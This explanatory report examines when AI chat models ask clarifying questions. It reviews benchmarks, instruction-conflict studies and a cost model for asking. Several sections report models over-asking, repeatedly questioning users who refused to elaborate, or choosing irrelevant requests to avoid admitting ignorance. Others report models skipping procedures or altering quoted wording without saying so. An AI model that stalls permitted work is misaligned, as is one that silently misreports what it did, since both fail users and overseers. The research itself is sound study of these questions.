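A developer can specify which instruction takes priority, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. When Pandey told the models that the skill took absolute precedence, the two stronger models followed it more often but still didn't follow it in 3% to 10% of runs. The smallest model followed it less often on factual and procedural conflicts.

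### What OpenAI tells developers

OpenAI's advice is mainly about preventing contradictions. Its current guide, *Using GPT-5.6*, recommends stating each instruction once and keeping the policy on permissions in one place. Repeating "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make the model request approval for safe actions that the developer expected it to take. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10% to 15%. That supports removing clutter in general, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the gain came from removing conflicts. The current guide doesn't contain the claim that conflicting rules cause more trouble than missing detail, although press coverage has credited it with that warning.

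Contradictory skill files can make GPT-6 Astra pause, so OpenAI strongly recommends that developers audit the files the model can read. OpenAI's prompt for tracing a pause to a line in a skill file also asks the model to separate what the file requires from the model's own interpretation. The model can then report a conflict that the developer may not have known about.

However, the prompt applies only when a skill stops the work or overrides the user, not when the user overrides the skill, which OpenAI's other prompt allows. A model could follow both prompts and never mention a company procedure that it skipped because of something the user said. The company might object to this, even though the user would probably be happy with it.

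*Using GPT-6.2*, OpenAI's guide to a newer model family, recommends that developers tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and state them, rather than stay silent or ask a question. The model should stop only if it is blocked, the scope changes significantly, the user has to make a decision, or the next step is destructive or irreversible. This advice is for unclear details, but it would also work for many conflicts. OpenAI also offers a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI publishes no figures on how often its models disclose conflicts with or without these prompts.

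### When users may prefer silence

Many people would rather have a finished answer than a comment on their inconsistency, and not every conflict needs pointing out. A user who asks for a formal letter and later says "make it casual" has changed their mind and doesn't need a reminder. Someone who asks for a concise but complete report wants a sensible balance, not a warning that the two goals compete. Neither Lee and colleagues nor He and colleagues asked users what they would have preferred, so the conflicts they counted as unmentioned may include some that users didn't want mentioned.

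In the two-reports request, whether this defence works depends on what the user meant by "under 100 words". If they only meant "short", a model that writes a brief summary and then quotes all six recommendations in full has probably done what they wanted. A note would add little, because the user can see at a glance that the text is over the limit and can ask for a shorter one.

The model might instead keep to the word limit by shortening the auditor's recommendations but leave them in quotation marks. This too could be what the user would have chosen, if they had a 100-word box to fill. But the user couldn't tell that the wording had changed without comparing the response with the original report, and a board member might rely on words the auditor never used. Failing to mention a conflict is much easier to defend when the user can see from the response which instruction the model didn't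 fully follow.

Developers may also want the model to stay silent when their own instruction prevails because they don't want every reply to mention rules that users have never seen, and some of those rules are confidential. But the model can usually say what it hasn't done without revealing why. If a tutoring company forbids full solutions, it's enough for the model to tell the student, "I can give you a hint for the next step, but not the whole answer."

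The preference for a finished answer counts more against asking questions than against adding short notes. He and colleagues regard asking for clarification as the best response to a conflict, better than choosing a resolution and disclosing it. Yet in their own experiment, a model told to ask often did so when there was no conflict. A needless question delays the work until the user replies, while a needless note takes a few seconds to read. For the two reports, the model could quote the recommendations in full, say that this exceeds the limit, and offer a shortened version. A user who did have a 100-word box to fill would need one more message to get the short version, but would know that it no longer quoted the auditor exactly.

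## How often do chat models ask about an ambiguous request?

Chat models rarely ask about ambiguous requests. When researchers gave them unclear requests without mentioning that they could ask questions, models released between 2023 and early 2026 asked for clarification at most about 10% of the time, and often less than 1%. Models ask far more often when the prompt says they can, but some then ask about clear requests nearly as often as unclear ones.

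### How researchers count questions

Testing how often a model asks about ambiguous requests requires prompts labeled as clear or ambiguous, a way to classify the responses, and usually someone to answer the model's questions.

Human annotators labeled AmbigQA's questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) instead deleted parts of complete requests, so they knew exactly what was missing. One full request was for a Japanese restaurant near University Avenue in Palo Alto for a business dinner at about $120 per person, ideally with a private room. The vague version was "Palo Alto Japanese food".

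A judge model then sorts the responses. The simplest scheme has two classes, asking and answering. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, adds a third for responses that state an assumption and proceed. A two-class scheme would probably count such a response the same as one that guesses without saying so.

Judging the clarifying question itself is harder. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* separates ambiguity that is visible in the wording, as in "Who won?", from ambiguity that takes knowledge to detect, such as whether "Georgia" means the country or the US state. It grades clarifying questions only for the second kind, because the only possible reference answer to "Who won?" is a generic request for more detail.

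The simulated user has the complete request in its prompt. In VagueBench, built by Zhang, Bao and colleagues, the simulated user reveals a detail only when the model asks about it. A question about budget gets "around $120 per person", while a question about something other than the missing details gets a reply like "you decide for me". Researchers can count how many missing details each question recovers. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) scores the final answer separately from the decision to ask, since a model can ask a good question and still get the answer wrong.

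A test also needs clear prompts. "Which report do you mean?" is a good question if the user attached two reports and a pointless one if they attached only one. Suppose three models each get 100 unclear and 100 clear prompts:

| Model | Unclear: asks | Unclear: answers | Clear: asks | Clear: answers | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Never asks | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
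| Asks selectively | 70 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 80% |

If only the unclear prompts were scored, the model that always asks would get a perfect score and beat the selective one. *CLEAT* (2026) compared several methods on both clear and unclear prompts and found that methods that asked about equally often could differ substantially in how often they correctly decided whether to ask.

The results also depend on how many of the prompts are unclear. If only one request in ten were unclear, the selective model would ask seven useful questions and nine needless ones per hundred requests. It would be right about whether to ask 88% of the time, but 9 of its 16 questions would be needless.

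### Recognizing ambiguity without asking about it

An early explanation for why models asked so few questions was that they didn't notice ambiguity. CLAMBER, a 2024 benchmark of about 12,000 items by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from VagueBench's), found that models were poor at identifying unclear requests. Asking them to reason step by step or showing them worked examples helped only slightly and could make them overconfident.

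Su and Cardie tested a different explanation, that models recognize ambiguity but don't act on it. They used the 575 ambiguous questions in their AmbigQA sample, 425 unambiguous ones, and 2,460 rewrites that each spelled out one reading of an ambiguous question. They gave these to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family, with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. In one setting the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each one was ambiguous. GPT-5 nano then checked the answers for refusals and clarifying questions.

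The table gives results for six of the models without the passages.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: unambiguous questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
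| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

GPT-4.1 labeled three quarters of 575 ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but when it had to answer them, it asked for clarification on only two. It refused to answer nearly as rarely. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing".

The second column weakens the evidence that the models know when a question is ambiguous. GPT-4o also called 62% of the unambiguous questions and 65% of the rewrites ambiguous. If ambiguous and unambiguous questions count equally, no model judged more than about 62% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification every time it called a question ambiguous, more than a third of its clarifying questions would have been unnecessary. These figures may slightly understate the models' accuracy, because the models could have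 noticed readings that the annotators missed.

The rates of asking also need some caution. In Su and Cardie's description, the model in the answering setting "is asked to answer it directly", and a model that follows that instruction won't ask anything. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but it asked about clear questions just as often as ambiguous ones. (An appendix lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in place of the 3.5 models, so it isn't certain which generation the Claude figures describe.)

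The Wikipedia passages made the models more accurate but less likely to ask for clarification. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on unambiguous questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Haiku asked about roughly 14 ambiguous questions instead of 28, while its needless clarifying questions fell from about 23 to 2. Haiku therefore asked less often but more selectively, though these counts are very small.

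GPT-4o called fewer questions of both kinds ambiguous when it had the passages. Su and Cardie think the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer, rather than using them to find other readings. For the same reason, a chat model that searches the web before it replies might become less likely to ask a clarifying question.

Asking a clarifying question wouldn't have fixed most of the wrong answers. Without the passages, GPT-4.1 correctly answered only 55% of the questions rewritten to say exactly what the user meant.

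### Newer models on vague requests

VagueBench tested newer models on requests closer to what people type. Zhang, Bao and colleagues collected over 100,000 requests to a commercial assistant and kept the 4,930 that were complete enough to make vaguer. One vaguer version of each request hides what the user wants done but keeps the details, so "summarize this article" becomes "work on this article". A second version also removes most of the details. The test set has 250 requests, each in its original form and both vaguer versions.

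| Model | Asked: goal unclear | Asked: goal unclear and details missing | Asked: complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | Not reported |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, with a prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |

GPT-5.4 asked clarifying questions about 27 of the vaguest requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But GPT-5.4 asked much more often when requests were also missing details, while Claude's rate hardly changed.

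Zhang and colleagues take the prompt's effect on Qwen3.5 as evidence that the model could already ask but was suppressing that ability. But the prompt made the model ask more often without making it much better at telling when to ask. With the prompt, it asked about complete requests more often than about those with an unclear goal. Across the vaguest and the complete requests, it correctly decided whether to ask 52% of the time, up from 50% without the prompt.

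The missing figures in the last column matter for the same reason. A low rate of asking about vague requests is a fault only if the model could ask more often without also asking needless questions when requests are clear, and the test doesn't measure this for the three commercial models.

Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA, where it asked for clarification on 5.1% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie found a much lower rate, 0.3%, for GPT-4.1, but the two studies used different prompts, so the difference is only weak evidence that OpenAI's models have come to ask more often. GPT-5.4's scores imply that about two thirds or more of its requests for clarification were on questions that really were ambiguous.

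Whether the vague requests needed a question at all is debatable. Two graduate students judged 100 of them, and each thought at least 96% of those with an unclear goal, and all of the vaguest ones, called for a question. However, they could also see the complete request, and "Palo Alto Japanese food" naturally seems to leave a lot out after reading about the business dinner and the private room. Someone who saw only those four words might expect a list of restaurants, and many users would be happy to get one. GPT-5.4's 10.8% rate of asking therefore doesn't mean that it failed the other 89% of users.

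None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra or the current models from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as more likely to ask than its earlier models, but even if that is accurate, the model could still answer most vague requests without asking. If it asked about the vaguest requests three times as often as GPT-5.4, it would still answer two thirds of them straight away. OpenAI was also writing mainly about long tasks, where too many questions can already be a problem. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents, flagged GPT-5.2 for over-asking in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything.

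### When the user's reply doesn't help

VagueBench's simulated user is brief but cooperative, and never misleads the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate, so the VagueBench results are probably an upper bound on what clarifying questions can achieve. *ClarifyMT-Bench* includes such users. It has 6,120 conversations, made by continuing each of 1,020 ambiguous requests with six kinds of user. Language models wrote nearly all of the requests.

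In one example, a user wants a plan for a three-day trip, and the assistant asks for the destination, dates, budget and activities. A precise user gives all four. Others say "somewhere in Japan", ask whether Japan is safe, contradict themselves about the budget, or ask to stay in Kyoto near the Eiffel Tower. Another refuses to clarify and tells the assistant to just make the plan.

The model must either answer or ask another question. The benchmark counts answering as correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking as correct after the other four types of reply. The table shows how often three of the ten tested models chose correctly.

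| User's reply | Right choice | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Answer | 69.2% | 36.8% | 48.7% |
| Vague | Ask | 81.9% | 94.8% | 95.5% |
| Off-topic | Ask | 89.1% | 96.1% | 94.5% |
| Contradictory | Ask | 82.0% | 91.9% | 97.4% |
| Factually wrong | Ask | 69.9% | 93.7% | 83.7% |
| Refusal | Answer | 40.7% | 35.6% | 14.5% |
| Average | | 72.1% | 74.8% | 72.4% |

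Unlike the models that almost never asked, these models often kept asking questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question after 63% of users' precise replies, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept questioning 85% of the users who had refused to say more. A model that asked every time would score 67% on average, because asking is right for four of the six kinds of user. The best of the ten models, Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 77%, and o3 scored below 67%.

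The difference is probably due mainly to the prompt. *ClarifyMT-Bench* tells the model to decide between answering and asking, and to begin with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". Under these instructions, the models asked a clarifying question for 53% to 89% of the original ambiguous requests. So the benchmark measures how models choose when reminded that they can ask, and ordinary users don't give that reminder. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tests search agents both with and without such a reminder.

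The benchmark's paper nonetheless concludes that models ask too rarely, and that this gets worse as a conversation goes on. The evidence for the decline is weaker than it looks, because the later scores seem to count a decision as right only if the earlier one was also right. They would then fall even if a model decided equally well in every turn. For example, o3 chose correctly in 71.8% of first turns and averaged 64.2% over the six kinds of reply, which also come in the second turn. The benchmark gives it 46.1% for the second turn, which is 71.8% of 64.2%. The same multiplication gives the second-turn scores of all ten models to within a percentage point.

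Some of the apparent over-asking may also be reasonable. The benchmark seems to score questions by the kind of user rather than by what a particular reply left open. After a precise reply about Kyoto, for example, Claude might sensibly have asked which city the user was flying from, and the benchmark would have marked this as a mistake. Asking more questions is harder to defend when the user has said "anything is fine".

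Studies with simulated users also can't measure how answering questions affects people. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. Those who first answered two clarifying questions were more satisfied with the responses. They also spent less time checking them and accepted more of them unchanged, including responses that broke one of their stated requirements.

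### When a picture lacks the information

With images, the user may have to do something before the model can answer. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on pictures of objects that were hard to identify, such as objects hidden behind blocks, blurred, badly cropped or drawn with only a few strokes. The model could ask the user to move the blocks, improve the image or add to the drawing, and would then see the new picture. After pictures that models could often identify immediately were removed, 7,557 cases remained.

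In the main test, each model chose from a list containing four possible objects, one or more requests for help, and an option to say it didn't know. The models identified 79.8% of the objects when they saw a clear picture from the start. When they had to ask for one, their accuracy was more than 60 percentage points lower. For objects behind blocks, accuracy was 8.2%, compared with 98.3% when nothing was in the way.

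GPT-5.2, the newest model in the test, averaged 24.8%. Most of this came from the cropped photographs, where it recognized 93.6% of the objects and almost never asked for a better view. De Min and colleagues suspect it may have seen these photographs in training. It averaged about 13% on the other six kinds of picture and almost never asked the user to move the blocks.

Some smaller models asked for help more often, but not because they understood what was missing. De Min and colleagues replaced the useful requests with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a drawing. One version of LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, chose these irrelevant requests 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the useful ones. It seems to have chosen them to avoid answering "I do not know" rather than to get information. A test that counted only requests for help would have rated it above models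 that asked less often but more sensibly.

Hints, such as telling the models that moving the object in front might help, had a similar effect. They raised average accuracy by about eight points, to 25.8%, which was no better than choosing at random. In 16% of cases the model kept requesting new pictures until it reached the limit.

The models did even worse when writing freely, which is closer to normal use than choosing from a list. None of the 17 open models in this part of the study made a useful request for clarification in more than 11% of cases on average. This part didn't include OpenAI's models, and many of the open models are small or date from 2024 or earlier.

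### How people compare

It is hard to say whether these rates are too low without knowing how often people ask clarifying questions. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compares real conversations with ChatGPT (from the WildChat collection) and Microsoft's Bing Chat to MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which one person plays the assistant and helps another with tasks such as booking a restaurant. GPT-4o mini labelled each message by its function.

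The study's best-known finding is that language models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. The humans were the users in the same conversations, who clarified in 6% of their messages, compared with 2% for the models. But users and assistants have different roles, and the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their messages. On this measure, the models asked about as often as people in the same role.

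The models asked far fewer follow-up questions, though, which seek additional information rather than the meaning of something already said. Users asked 15.6 times as many of these as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Some of them may be clarifying questions in the sense used here. For example, when a human assistant asks what price range the customer wants, the answer changes which restaurant they book, but Shaikh and colleagues might have counted the question as a follow-up. Their annotators at first disagreed mainly about which category a question belonged in. The equal 2% rates therefore probably understate how much more often people ask clarifying questions than models do.

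The models often said too much instead of asking. They gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Users corrected the models in 18% of the messages they sent, and the human assistants in 3%. The tasks may explain part of this gap, since booking a restaurant is simpler than much of what people ask ChatGPT to do.

Shaikh and colleagues also made a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. Some need a clarifying question, some need a follow-up question, and some need neither. The models tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded appropriately to 96% of the messages that needed no question but to only about 2% of the rest. They scored roughly 25% overall, about what a model would get if it never asked anything.

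The labels here are also questionable. They come from a model that predicts, from the opening message alone, whether the user will later have to correct or clarify something. The model was only modestly better than chance, although the researchers kept just the cases where it was right and most confident. One message labeled as needing clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?" A doctor might want to know more before answering, but a user who wanted a list of common causes would find a clarifying question annoying.

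*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people seldom asked for clarification when someone's language was ambiguous, and that most of the ambiguity seemed deliberate, to keep the conversation efficient. When people did ask, they often acted first and then checked whether they had done the right thing. Language models, especially those that reason before answering, were more inclined to ask. An ideal assistant might therefore answer many of the prompts that researchers label as ambiguous without asking for clarification.

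### Models inside products

VagueBench tested the commercial models through their makers' APIs, not in the apps most people use. A product's system prompt can change how often a model asks. In the Claude apps, for example, Claude is supposed to attempt an answer before it asks a question. A judge that sorts responses into only two classes might count such a response as an answer, even if it ended with a useful question.

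Memory can also make a clarifying question unnecessary, as when ChatGPT has stored which Giants team a user follows. In a test where the model has no information about the user, the same direct answer would be a guess made without telling the user.

The Bing Chat logs do come from a product, but Shaikh and colleagues couldn't see its system prompt, so they couldn't tell how much of its behaviour came from the model and how much from Microsoft's instructions.

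## When is a clarifying question worth its cost?

Chat models answer most unclear requests without asking a clarifying question. Whether that is a fault depends on how likely and how serious a wrong guess would be, compared with the trouble to the user of answering a question.

### The calculation

Let p be the chance that the likeliest reading of a request is the right one, L the loss if the model acts on a wrong reading, c the cost of asking, and q the chance that the user's reply settles the matter. A silent guess costs (1 − p)L on average. A question always costs c, and if the reply doesn't settle the matter the model has to guess anyway, so asking costs c + (1 − q)(1 − p)L. Asking therefore beats a silent guess when

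q(1 − p)L > c.

Suppose a user wants one of two files summarised, and a model assigns an 80% probability to one of them being the right file. Summarising the wrong file would waste 10 minutes, while answering a question would take the user 1 minute and always identify the right file. Guessing would then waste 2 minutes on average, twice as long as asking would take.

Stating the assumption works better than either. If the summary begins by naming the file, a user who wanted the other one might lose only 2 minutes before correcting the model. The extra sentence takes about 0.1 minutes to read, so the average time lost is 0.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5 minutes.

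The next table varies these numbers, with q = 1 throughout and all times in minutes.

| Case | p | L | Silent guess | Stated assumption | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Two equally likely readings | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| One reading almost certain | 0.98 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Deleting files | 0.98 | 600 | 12 | 12.1 | 1 |

When two readings are equally likely, asking a question takes slightly less time on average than stating an assumption. This may be why OpenAI wants its models to assume that "Rochester" means the city in New York, but not to guess which of the three Giants teams a user means. If 90% of people who ask about Rochester mean the one in New York, stating that assumption takes an average of 0.3 minutes. With three equally likely teams, it takes 1.4 minutes, which is longer than asking. OpenAI gives no such figures,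 so this is only a possible justification.

The last row is for files that took ten hours to make. A stated assumption doesn't help here because the user reads it after the files are gone. The model would have to be more than 99.8% sure for a silent guess to be better than a question. Making an action reversible can remove the need to ask. If the model instead moved the files to a folder from which the user could restore them in 2 minutes, a silent guess would waste 0.04 minutes of the user's time on average, too little to justify a question.

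### Choosing among questions

The same reasoning applies when a request has many possible readings and the model could ask many different questions. In decision theory, the value of information is the expected result of acting after hearing the answer, minus the expected result of acting now. If every answer would lead to the same action, the question has no value, however much the answer reveals about the user.

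*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has models estimate the value of asking a clarifying question before each turn. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want and predicts how the user would answer a candidate question in each case. It then works out how each answer would change its probabilities and its best action. It asks the most valuable question only if that question's value exceeds a fixed cost.

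The method was tested with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. In one game, the model had to identify one of 100 animals for 1 point, and in another it had to diagnose one of 15 diseases for 10 points. With the same penalty per question, the method kept asking about the diseases after a rule based on confidence alone had stopped, because a correct diagnosis was worth more points.

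The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but it still asked too often when questions carried a high penalty. At the highest penalty in one test, it scored −0.96 with Gemini, while a model that never asked scored 0. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals, which is worrying because mistakes about diseases were penalized more heavily.

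A simpler approach, asking whichever question most reduces uncertainty, can waste questions on details that don't affect the task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with a value-based one on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini, uncertainty-based methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the value-based method to reach similar accuracy. In simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, the value-based method satisfied about as many preferences as a model that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

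More reasoning didn't have the same effect. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the model used the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information.

### Unhelpful replies and interruptions

The calculation needs a realistic value for q. In *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied a system that turns questions about hospital records into database queries. In conversations with 21 healthcare professionals, one reply settled 36 of 42 clarification exchanges, or 86%. Four more took two or three rounds, and two ended without a reply. If q is 0.86, a question about the two files would take 1 minute and save an average of 1.7 minutes.

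The formula treats an unhelpful reply as harmless, but a wrong reply can turn a correct guess into a mistake. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), people answered questions to find a particular product, and 12% to 17% of their answers contradicted the product's description. Suppose 15% of replies about the two files were wrong and the model always followed them. Asking would then take an average of 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.5 minutes, more than the silent guess.

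The burden of a question also depends on what else the user is doing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe two coding agents that stop at the same time. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. The same person has to answer both, so answering one agent can delay the other's task. Wang and colleagues count the interruption, the time spent answering and the delay as separate burdens. They prove that no rule is always optimal if it ranks each agent's question without considering the others.

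An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking earlier, because the answer can arrive while it works. It can also search for the answer itself, though each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search succeeds 25% of the time. The chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two.

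Wang and colleagues ran simulations with three or four tasks and found that a policy that accounted for how tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with common rules for when to ask. They assumed that people always answer correctly and that the agents know all the costs and probabilities, so the savings would probably be smaller in practice.

### Estimating the likeliest reading

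A model could estimate p by outputting a percentage, but such figures can be inaccurate, as with the diseases. It could also generate several answers to the same request and measure how often they agree. However, answers can disagree either because the request is unclear or because the model lacks the facts.

If a user asks "Who won the US Open?", a model might answer Novak Djokovic one time and Coco Gauff the next. Both answers can be right, one for the men's singles and one for the women's, and the user can answer a clarifying question in two words. But if the user had already named the event and the year, different answers would mean that the model didn't know who won. The user presumably doesn't know either, so asking wouldn't help, and the model should look up the answer or say it isn't sure.

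Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic. They class uncertainty about what the user means as aleatoric, because it comes from the situation itself and more factual knowledge wouldn't remove it. A lack of knowledge reduces q in the calculation, because the model may still be unable to answer after the user explains exactly what they want.

In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that GPT-3 answered 51.8% of their factual questions correctly without clarification and 61.8% with it, so more than a third of its answers were still wrong after clarification. When they gave every possible reading of a question equal weight, clarification raised accuracy from 22.7% to 40.8%. People who mean something unusual therefore have the most to gain from a clarifying question.

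Zhang and Choi also introduced a method called Intent-Sim, which tries to measure only the uncertainty about meaning:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It plays the part of the user and answers that question ten times.
3. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing.
4. The spread of answers across the groups, measured as entropy, indicates how unclear the request is.

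One request was to translate "There, on the trunk." In 60% of the simulated replies, "trunk" meant the back of a car, and in 40% it meant a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. Another request was for the number of Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has. The simulated user meant awards won in 80% of the replies and nominations in 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If all ten replies were equivalent, the entropy would be zero. The share of the largest group could serve as a rough estimate of p if the simulated replies resemble those of real users.

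The tests covered factual questions, translation from English to French, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each method could request clarification for a fixed share of the inputs and had to choose the ones where clarification would help most. When GPT-3 answered factual questions and could request clarification for 30% of them, Intent-Sim achieved 49% of the improvement that came from clarifying every question. Choosing at random would achieve about 30%.

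However, measuring the spread of the model's own answers did equally well in that test. Intent-Sim was the best method in four of six model-task combinations, but its score for picking out the right inputs ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On translation with a 30% limit, it did worse than choosing at random. The models were GPT-3 and two versions of Llama 2, all from 2023 or earlier. A separate system supplied good clarifying questions and answers. The results are stronger evidence for separating the two kinds of uncertainty than for using Intent-Sim to do it.

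### Ambiguity relative to the model

Tang, Tomov and colleagues argue in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) that whether a model should ask a clarifying question depends on which answers it knows. Their example, "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. They call this world ambiguity. A model that knows only the 2016 film can give just one answer, so the question has no model ambiguity for it.

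The CircleClar method estimates which answers a model knows. It prompts the model several times to list every plausible answer to a question. For each candidate, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer fits, such as by adding "in the 1967 animated film", and then answers the rewritten question repeatedly. CircleClar keeps the candidate if the model reliably gives that answer. The model should decline to answer if no candidates remain, give the answer if one remains, and ask a clarifying question if several remain.

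On 100 carefully checked questions, CircleClar recovered the known answers with an F1 score of 74% for GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 64% for the next best method. For GPT-5.5, an adapted older method scored 78%, compared with 69% for CircleClar. CircleClar was best in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Simply adding the three-way rule to the prompt brought little consistent improvement.

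Intent-Sim and most of the other methods were close to chance at detecting model ambiguity. This is partly because Tang and colleagues defined a question as ambiguous only if the model knew at least two of its answers, whereas Intent-Sim is designed to estimate what the user might mean, whether or not the model knows the answers.

The three-way rule helps avoid pointless questions, but it can serve the user badly. A model that knows only the 2016 film would answer "Scarlett Johansson" to someone who meant the 1967 one, and that person might believe it. Naming the film in the answer would prevent this and add only a few words. A model may also know that two films exist without knowing both casts. If it can search the web, it is still worth asking which film the user means. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out readings that a model can recognize but not answer.

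CircleClar also doesn't account for how likely each reading is. It would call for a question if the model had answers for two readings, even if 99% of users meant the same one. It can therefore help estimate q by showing whether the model could use the reply, but it can't provide p.

### The case for answering first

If a model answers straight away, using the most likely reading of the request, most users need nothing more. The rest can work from that answer and correct what is wrong, whereas a model that asks first has to predict which details matter.

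Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found some support for this with simulated users. When the user could correct an answer, their method asked fewer questions than when the first answer was final. Even counting the corrections, it needed fewer clarifications in total. The other methods didn't adapt this way.

But the simulated user had a definite goal and corrected any answer that didn't address it. Real users can correct a wrong guess only if they notice it. They can easily spot a list of colleges in the wrong state, but a plausible number calculated for the wrong group of patients is hard to catch. Answering first is therefore most attractive when the answer makes it obvious how the model interpreted the request and nothing irreversible depends on that answer.

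A model can also answer and ask at the same time. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that search engine users can skip a clarifying question and go directly to the results, so the question is little burden to anyone who doesn't need it.

### The case for asking first

People often don't know which details matter. Someone with a rash may not think to mention a recent infection, and can't tell from a confident answer that the infection was relevant. If the person adds the missing details later, the model may also rely too heavily on its earlier answer, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* found.

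A question that comes after an answer is also easy to miss. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) interviewed people while they used chatbots for their own health questions (*Towards Better Health Conversations*). In one study, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked at least four questions before answering over one that answered immediately and then asked questions. One participant said the chatbot that asked first felt more like talking to a doctor.

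In a second study, the chatbot gave longer answers and put its questions at the end or in the middle. Only one of ten participants answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". This is a risk for Claude because it is supposed to attempt an answer before asking, and many users may never reply to a question that follows several paragraphs.

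Yet participants in the second study also said they valued long, comprehensive answers. Sayres and colleagues therefore built a version that showed the current answer in one column and its questions in another. The 130 people who compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the new version for helpfulness, relevant questions and fit to their situation, but had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which chatbot they would use in future. Both the layout and the model's behaviour changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the questions.

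### Satisfaction, time and abandonment

Doctors responded more strongly in the study by Lee and colleagues. Fourteen physicians tried one version of the hospital database system that could converse with them and one that couldn't. The conversational version averaged 85.9 out of 100 for usability and the other 68.2, and 13 of the 14 physicians found the conversational version "much" more satisfying. Unlike the other version, it also let them refine results and suggested what to ask next, so the difference can't all be credited to clarifying questions.

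The physicians' work suggests that clarifying questions are worth more in specialised tasks. When users wrote their own requests, the system asked for clarification 25% of the time, compared with 2% for requests that the researchers carefully specified. Almost two thirds of the exchanges depended on medical or database knowledge, such as which patients belonged in a group.

Programmers can also find that a model asks too few questions. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), 33 people with programming experience worked with coding agents and often made this complaint about GPT-5. For a model trained to ask more, they rated the number of questions "about right" in 79% of cases, though some found its questions excessive or generic.

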